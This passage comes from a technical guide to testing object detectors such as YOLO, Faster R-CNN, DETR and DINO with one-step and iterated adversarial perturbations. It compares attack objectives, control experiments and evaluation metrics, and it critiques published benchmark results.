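False labels are more practical than a hand-written logit loss because the detector's own training code selects the boxes and computes every term. In the mislabelling attack, the objectness and localisation terms also keep each box in place while its label changes. They contribute little at the clean image, where the boxes already fit, but they counteract drift over many steps. With a loss made only of class logits, a box may move or disappear as its label changes.

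The disadvantage is that the training loss fixes the boxes and weights, so the tester can't choose them. A logit loss can include the neighbouring boxes that NMS deletes, and it can lower the logits of one set of classes while raising those of another. Chow and colleagues write that DAG, the iterated logit attack, can't directly attack one-stage detectors because it relies on region proposals. That restriction comes from how DAG collects its boxes, and its sum of logit differences would work on any list of candidates.

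Not every detector has a separate objectness loss. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* adapts TOG to five models and hides objects from SSD and RetinaNet using the classification loss, which includes a background class. For Faster R-CNN, it combines the objectness loss of the proposal stage with the classification loss of the second stage. Its attacks change only the pixels of one object to disrupt another. Vanishing attacks succeeded more often than mislabelling attacks on all five detectors, which fits the paper's prediction that "background" is easier to reach because it includes everything without a label.

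### "No object" and one-to-one matching

DETR-style detectors have no objectness score. The original DETR includes "no object" in each query's softmax, so a tester hides an object by raising that logit above all the class logits and invents one by lowering it in an empty query. Some successors, including Deformable DETR, use a sigmoid for each class instead. In these detectors, a query is empty when all its class scores are low, so the tester lowers those scores to hide an object and raises them to invent one.

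The training loss first pairs each real object with one query, choosing the pairs with the lowest total matching cost, and labels all remaining queries "no object". This complicates an untargeted attack. Suppose query 7 detects a bus with a probability of 0.97, while query 12 has almost the same box but assigns "no object" a probability of 0.98. Raising the loss lowers the bus logit in query 7, with a weight of 0.03, and the "no object" logit in query 12, with a weight of 0.02. If "bus" is query 12's second most likely class, the detection may disappear from query 7 and reappear in query 12.

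An empty label set avoids this problem. With nothing to match, every query has the target "no object", and query 7 gets a weight of about 0.97. The box loss contributes nothing because there are no pairs to compare. For mislabelling, the tester can include every query whose box overlaps the object, as with the candidate boxes of other detectors.

Matching also makes iterated attacks less predictable. The pairing is discrete, so the gradient doesn't account for it, but it can change after any step and abruptly redirect the attack to a different query. Keeping the clean image's pairing throughout prevents this. A single-step attack avoids the problem because it computes the pairing only once.

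### Tests on transformer detectors

One-step results for DETR come from Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*. They attacked four versions of DETR using only the classification loss, and scored them on 5,000 COCO images with average precision (AP) over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For the smallest version, AP fell from 42.0% to 32.7% after a sign step with ε = 0.03, to 29.3% with 0.05 and to 18.8% with 0.1. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would lower the loss. Since AP fell, the code presumably raised it.)

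Ten PGD steps reduced AP to 9.5%. PGD did far more damage than the ε = 0.05 step, even though it could change each pixel by at most 10 grey levels, compared with almost 13 for that step. In YOLOv4, by contrast, extra steps on the classification loss gained at most 0.4 points. DETR's classification loss includes a "no object" class for every query, so it partly serves as an objectness loss.

Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack that adds box losses and the losses from DETR's intermediate layers. It reached 8.4% on the same model, with perturbations less visible than PGD's. No experiment separates the effect of the box losses from that of the intermediate-layer losses.

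They report that FGSM transferred best from DETR to Faster R-CNN, but they calculate the transfer rate by dividing Faster R-CNN's loss of AP by DETR's. For the smallest DETR, the rates were 66.9% for FGSM with ε = 0.05 and 54.8% for PGD. Multiplying these rates by DETR's AP losses gives drops of about 8 and 18 points for Faster R-CNN, so PGD reduced its AP by roughly twice as much.

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, tested newer models with the AFOG attack. AFOG raises the sum of the box and classification losses, using the detector's clean output as the labels. It starts from random noise so that the box loss has a usable gradient. Over ten steps within ε = 0.031, it also learns a map that strengthens the perturbation in some areas and weakens it in others. A vanishing version uses an empty label set, and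 an inventing version treats every raw prediction, however weak, as a real object with a score of 1. These are five of the twelve results on COCO, in mAP.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing | Inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| AlignDETR | 51.4% | 18.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
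| DETA | 62.9% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

The vanishing attack beat the general one on 11 of the 12 detectors. Competing queries may be one reason. DETA, the detector most robust to the general attack, replaces one-to-one matching with a rule based on IoU and brings back NMS, so several queries may be able to detect each object. Yahn and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their vanishing result shows that DETA's apparent robustness depends on the attack's objective.

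The learned map contributes less than the choice of objective. It improved the adversarial mAP by 15.1% on average, with a maximum of 30.6% on the InternImage detector. If these are relative reductions, InternImage's mAP would have dropped from 56.9% to about 10.5% without the map, compared with 7.3% with it. There is no one-step baseline.

Yahn and colleagues also claim an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin, but that attack was transferred from a different model, whereas AFOG had full access to Swin. On YOLOv3, TOG reduced mAP to 0.56% and AFOG only to 2.28%, perhaps because AFOG omits the objectness loss. The equations for AFOG add the update and the pseudocode subtracts it, so anyone who reimplements the attack should check the direction with a very small step.

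### Choosing a term for the test

The right objective depends on the error that would matter in use.

| Question | Objective for a single step |
|---|---|
| Can the detector miss an object? | Lower the objectness of every box around it, or raise "background" or "no object" above the class logits |
| Can it report something that isn't there? | Raise the objectness of empty boxes, or lower "no object" in empty queries |
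| Can it confuse two particular classes? | Raise the wrong class's logit minus the correct one's, in every box around the object |
| Can it misplace an object? | Raise the localisation loss against the true box, and measure the shift directly |
| How far can overall accuracy fall? | Try objectness, the summed loss and an empty label set separately |

For the last question, the tester can keep whichever perturbation does the most damage to each image, because all of them stay within the same ε. The tester should judge damage by the final detections, because choosing by total loss, as Choi and Tian's defence does, may favour a perturbed image whose loss is high but whose boxes and labels are still correct.

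## Checking what the perturbation did

A sign step changes the pixels, which changes the logits. The logits in turn change the objective and the scores, and thresholding and duplicate removal turn the scores into the final detections. A step can succeed at one stage and have no effect at the next, so the tester should check the objective, then the logits, then the detections.

### From the objective to the detections

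Take one candidate box around a bus, in a detector with sigmoid scores and a confidence threshold of 0.5. The tester lowers the bus logit minus the truck logit and gets these values:

| | Clean image | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Bus logit | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Truck logit | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Objective (bus minus truck) | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Bus score | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Truck score | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Detection | bus | bus |

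The change in the objective should roughly match the first-order prediction. Clipping and rounding alter some of the pixel changes, so the prediction should use the finished image $x'$:

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_i g_i\,(x'_i - x_i)$$

Suppose the predicted change is −4.0 and the objective falls by 3.2. That is 80% of the prediction, so the computation works and the model is fairly linear over this distance. If the ratio of actual to predicted change is near 1 for a tiny step but much lower at the full ε, the code is probably right and the loss surface is curved.

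The same fall of 3.2 can have different results depending on how much each logit moved. If it came entirely from the bus logit, the bus score would drop to 0.45 and the detector would report nothing. If it came entirely from the truck logit, the truck score would rise to 0.77 and the detector could report both a bus and a truck. In the table, both logits moved in the intended direction, but neither moved far enough to change the output.

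Whether the attack worked therefore depends on the final detections, which the tester should compute at the threshold the product will use. At a threshold of 0.25, the box in the table would get both labels. A small change in a logit can also remove a detection. At a threshold of 0.5, if a bus logit falls from 0.08 to −0.04, the score drops from 0.52 to 0.49 and the bus disappears.

Some papers report confidence scores instead of detections. *ARMOR* (2026), which defends aerial car detectors against adversarial patches, uses the average confidence over all real cars as its main measure and adds average precision to account for false alarms. An average can hide what happened to individual cars. If ten cars start at 0.90, the average falls to 0.72 whether every score drops to 0.72 or two scores drop to zero and the rest stay the same. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds all ten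 cars in the first case but misses two in the second.

A low confidence threshold can also make an attack look weaker than it is. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes physical tests with 18 aircraft at a scale of 1:400. It counts an aircraft as unrecognised only if its confidence is below 0.2, although it gives the usual threshold as around 0.45. An aircraft with a score of 0.3 would therefore count as detected in these tests but not at the usual threshold.

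### Random signs and a sweep over ε

If the detections changed, the tester still has to show that the gradient was responsible. The simplest control replaces the gradient's signs with random ones and applies the same ε, clipping and rounding. If this does as much damage as the sign step, the detector is simply sensitive to noise. DAG's shuffled perturbations served the same purpose. Random signs are a fairer control than uniform noise between −ε and ε, whose Euclidean norm is smaller by a factor of about 1.7.

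Random perturbations can also reveal gradient masking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend trying at least 10,000 of them per image and checking that they succeed less often than the white-box attack. A few samples are enough to estimate the average effect of noise, but finding rare failures takes many more. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) suggests plotting the loss along a random direction and along the adversarial one. If the loss rises faster along the random direction, the gradient is a poor guide to which perturbations increase the loss.

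A sweep over ε rules out a result that depends on one lucky or unlucky value. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as ε grows. This holds for an attack that can use any perturbation within ε, but a single sign step can overshoot, as Kurakin and colleagues found on Inception v3. To allow for this, the tester can count an object as lost at a given ε if any tested step of that size or smaller made the detector lose it, so the measured success rate can't fall as ε grows.

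The loss is worth plotting too. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) uses a steady rise in the loss on FGSM images as one of its checks for gradient masking.

The sweep over ε should continue until the model fails. Carlini and colleagues point out that a change of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image solid grey, leaving a detector nothing to find. If a detector still seems to work under a strong attack at that ε, the test is faulty.

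### The same objective under PGD

Running PGD with the same objective, boxes and ε shows whether the single step limited the attack. If PGD succeeds where FGSM failed, FGSM's failure isn't evidence of robustness. If both fail, the objective may be the problem, as with YOLOv4's classification loss, on which ten steps did little more damage than one.

Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, since Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to measure robustness. For PGD, they suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises, and trying about ten random starting points.

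PGD also relies on gradients, so gradient masking can defeat it too. Two other attacks help rule out masking. One estimates the perturbation's direction from the model's outputs alone, and the other transfers perturbations from a similar, undefended model. Both should do worse than a white-box attack unless the model's gradients are masked.

### The saved image

The tester should run all of these checks on the reloaded file, because rounding can weaken a perturbation. Bu and colleagues tested 20 attack tools and found that 14 became less successful when their images' pixel values were converted to whole numbers. The success rate of eight tools fell by more than 50%. Of the 14, only FGSM could avoid the loss through its settings, with a suitable ε.

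*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that many papers measure their perturbations on rounded images, but some don't mention rounding. *DMS* explains that some formats, such as TIFF and OpenEXR, can store fractional values. A test that depends on fractional values doesn't apply to a system that receives JPEG or 8-bit PNG files.

The reloaded image should also go through the detector's normal resizing. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG, the attack on transformer detectors, against DETR with a max norm of 30 grey levels. DETR's mAP fell from 80.3% on clean images to 13.23% on attacked images at the size AFOG had used. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions removed most of the damage, raising mAP to 66.56%.

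An attack's effect can even depend on the software that implements the detector. Winter and colleagues tried TOG's untargeted attack on two implementations of YOLOv3. It lowered the mAP of TOG's own version from 78.72% to 1.88%, but lowered the mAP of the version in MMDetection, a library of detectors, only from 75.84% to 59.47%. A tester should therefore compute the perturbation on the weights and code that will be in use.

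### Why a fall in mAP doesn't identify the error

In *DetectorDetective*, Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues used PGD to attack Faster R-CNN and found three kinds of error. In one image, the detector reported cars in the sky behind a kite. In another, it misplaced the box around a train, and in a third it labelled a bear as a dog but left the box in place. All three can lower mAP. A wrong label counts as a missed object in one class and a false alarm in another, and a badly misplaced box also counts as a missed object and a false alarm.

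Winter and colleagues propose two additional measures. $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ is average precision computed after merging all classes into one, so wrong labels don't affect it. The Classification Success Ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_c \text{TP}_c}{N_{\text{GT}}}$$

Here $\text{TP}_c$ is the number of correctly located and labelled objects of class $c$, and $N_{\text{GT}}$ is the number of real objects. For each real object, the evaluator takes the most confident box that overlaps it enough and checks the box's label.

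Suppose a test set contains five buses and five trucks. The detector finds all ten but labels two buses as trucks and two trucks as buses. The table compares this outcome with others, assuming that incorrect detections always score lower than correct ones.

| Outcome | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten found, four mislabelled | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Six correct, two buses and two trucks missed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
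| Six correct, boxes of two buses and two trucks misplaced | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All ten correct, plus ten false boxes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ distinguishes mislabelled objects from missed ones. Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but their formula divides by all real objects, so a missed object lowers it as much as a wrong label does. Dividing by the number of objects found avoids this. If there are ten real objects, the result is 6/10 when four are mislabelled and 6/6 when four are missed.

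None of the three measures distinguishes missed objects from misplaced boxes. The tester can do that by measuring each box's overlap with the real object.

The false boxes don't affect any of the measures because they all score lower than the real detections. The evaluator ranks boxes by score, so it finds every object before it reaches the false ones. If the false boxes scored higher, mAP and $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ would fall to 50% or less, but CSR would stay at 100%. A user could see ten false objects in either case, so the tester should also count false detections at the product's threshold.

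CSR counts every object equally, whereas mAP is an average over classes. In a set with 90 people and 10 buses, a detector that finds all the people and misses all the buses has a CSR of 90% but an mAP of 50%.

An evaluation can compare the attacked output with either the real objects or the detector's clean output. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* uses the clean detections as the reference and sets the clean AP to 100%, so objects the detector already missed don't count as successes for the attack. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten objects on the clean image and six of those after the step. It then misses 40% of the real objects, but the perturbation caused it to lose only two of the eight it had found, or 25%.

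Chow and colleagues also use the detections on the clean image as the baseline, and they define a separate success rate for each attack goal. The vanishing rate is the share of clean detections that no box covers after the attack, and the mislabelling rate is the share that receives the chosen wrong label. These rates are easier to interpret than a fall in mAP, but any false alarm on the clean image is counted as a real object.

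### A benchmark of four attacks on seven detectors

Winter and colleagues developed their measures for a benchmark published in February 2026. They trained all the detectors on COCO and tested them on the Pascal VOC 2007 test images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacks were:

- OSFD, which distorts the features a network uses to recognise objects and doesn't aim for a particular error.
- EBAD, which combines several source models to change an object's label.
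- CAA, which also changes labels but takes into account which objects usually appear together.
- PhantomSponges, which adds false objects, using the same perturbation for every image.

The benchmark includes no attack designed to hide objects, because no recent one had public code, and it doesn't test FGSM.

On YOLOv3, EBAD with ε = 30 lowered $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ from 79.6% to 64.1% and CSR from 85.8% to 42.0%, as one would expect from an attack on labels. OSFD lowered $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ to 5.2% and CSR to 25.6%. The detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, so the much lower $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ presumably means that many false boxes scored higher than the correct ones. PhantomSponges had a weaker effect, lowering $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ to 71.6% and CSR to 76.0%.

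The next table shows how well the attacks transferred. The last three columns give the fall in mAP as a percentage of the clean value, with the source model in the heading.

| Detector | Base network | Clean mAP | EBAD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
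| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

Winter and colleagues' conclusion that attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors is based only on DINO. DETR is also a transformer detector, and OSFD reduced its mAP by about 90%, as much as it did for convolutional models. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that in this test used a transformer, Swin-T, as its base network, lost 85.5% of its mAP. DINO's mAP fell most under perturbations made on Mask R-CNN, whose base network is a smaller version of DINO's. This fits the earlier finding that DAG transferred best between detectors with the same base network.

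DINO's small losses also don't show that it resists attacks in general, because no attack in the benchmark had access to its gradients. With full access, AFOG severely damaged a DINO model with the same type of base network.

(The published $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ and CSR results for Mask R-CNN are identical to those for FCOS in every column. At least one set is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to cite.)

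### What ε means in detection papers

The benchmark also measured the size of the perturbations in the finished images, in grey levels. LPIPS, in the last column, compares the features a trained network computes from two images. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do.

| Attack | Stated ε | Max norm | Euclidean size | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
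| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

EBAD's ε limits the total change, while CAA's ε limits only the change in each step. With ε set to 10 for both, CAA's largest change was therefore more than four times EBAD's. A table comparing the two attacks "at ε = 10" would be misleading unless it also gave the measured max norm.

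The max norm is also a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. At ε = 10, EBAD and CAA had similar LPIPS values despite very different max norms. Winter and colleagues observed informally that perturbations were hardly visible when the average LPIPS was below 0.2 and clearly visible when it was above 0.3.

They consider OSFD the most compelling case against the max norm, because its max norm is the lowest in the benchmark but its LPIPS is higher than EBAD's at ε = 10. This comparison is unsound because they measured OSFD's max norm at the image size the attack uses, and its other values after resizing the images to their original dimensions. Pascal VOC images are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 input values. If no value changed by more than 7, the Euclidean size could be at most $7\sqrt{750{,}000} \approx 6{,}062$. The reported average is 8,256, so the resized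 images must contain changes larger than 7 levels.

A sign step with ε = 8 on a typical VOC image of 500 by 375 pixels has a Euclidean norm of about 6,000, larger than EBAD's at ε = 10.

### Training on a mix of attacks

Winter and colleagues then fine-tuned YOLOv3 on perturbed images and tested it under the same attacks. These are some of the results, in mAP.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
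|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 6.0% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 63.7% |
| Clean | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2% | 66.3% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 66.8% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

Training on a mix of OSFD and EBAD gave the best overall result. The resulting model almost matched the specialised model on each of those two attacks, and it did better than either specialised model on CAA, which it hadn't trained on. Its clean mAP was half a point lower than with OSFD alone. On Faster R-CNN, training on the mix instead of OSFD alone raised mAP under EBAD from 51.5% to 62.1% and lowered mAP under OSFD by less than two points.

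Adding clean images to the training set helped little. Replacing three quarters of the CAA images with clean ones raised clean mAP by two points but lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0%.

Some of the scores are suspiciously high. The model trained on OSFD reached 73.9% under CAA with ε = 10, compared with 73.5% on clean images, and the one trained on EBAD also did better under weak attacks than without them. An effective attack computed on a detector's current weights shouldn't improve its score. Most likely, the test perturbations were computed on the original weights. If so, the results partly measure the attacks' failure to transfer to the fine-tuned models. This would also help explain why fine-tuning on clean images alone raised mAP under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%, a rise that Winter and colleagues attribute to the closer match between the training and test images. Recomputing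 the attacks on each fine-tuned model would show whether this explanation is correct.

### What a one-step test can support

If a sign step makes a detector miss a pedestrian in a saved image, and random signs of the same size don't, the test proves that the detector fails on an image within ε of an ordinary one. Random testing rarely finds such failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

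An engineer can't use the same test to estimate how often the detector will fail on the road. Camera noise, rain and glare don't follow the sign of a gradient, so a detector that loses half its mAP under FGSM may lose almost none to ordinary noise. Tests with realistic noise and weather measure that risk more directly.

A model's failure under FGSM doesn't show that an outsider could cause that failure. An attacker without the weights needs a perturbation that transfers from another model, and one who can only put a sticker on a bus can't adjust every pixel. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that isn't robust to norm-limited changes almost certainly won't be robust under more realistic conditions either. That is plausible for attackers who can make larger changes to the image, but less so for those who can't edit its pixels.

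If the sign step fails, a tester can claim only that one particular step, on one objective, didn't produce the error. The result doesn't cover rotations, patches or larger changes.

### What to report

Published attacks on detectors are hard to compare, partly because they use different models, datasets, measures and settings (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*). Some papers attack every class, while others attack only people. Definitions of "success rate" also vary. According to Winter and colleagues, a changed label counts as a success in EBAD if the box overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.3, while another attack's definition uses 0.5 and a confidence threshold that depends on the detector.

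Someone who wants to repeat a one-step test on a detector needs at least the following:

| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Weights, code version, input size and method of resizing |
| Goal | The error the test looks for, and whether it is targeted |
| Objective | The formula, the sign of the step, and the boxes, classes and weights in the sum |
| Perturbation | ε in grey levels, whether it limits the total change, and the largest change measured in the saved files |
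| Images | Dataset, split, number of images, any exclusions and the file format |
| Detection settings | Confidence threshold, NMS threshold and the IoU required for a correct box |
| Results | Clean and attacked mAP, AP_loc and CSR, with counts of missed, mislabelled, misplaced and false objects |
| Controls | Number of random-sign draws, all values of ε tried, and PGD's step size, number of steps and random starts |

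Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to release their code and the exact trained model, with a one-line script that runs the model on a given input. They ask for this because researchers who re-evaluated published defences in an earlier study spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.
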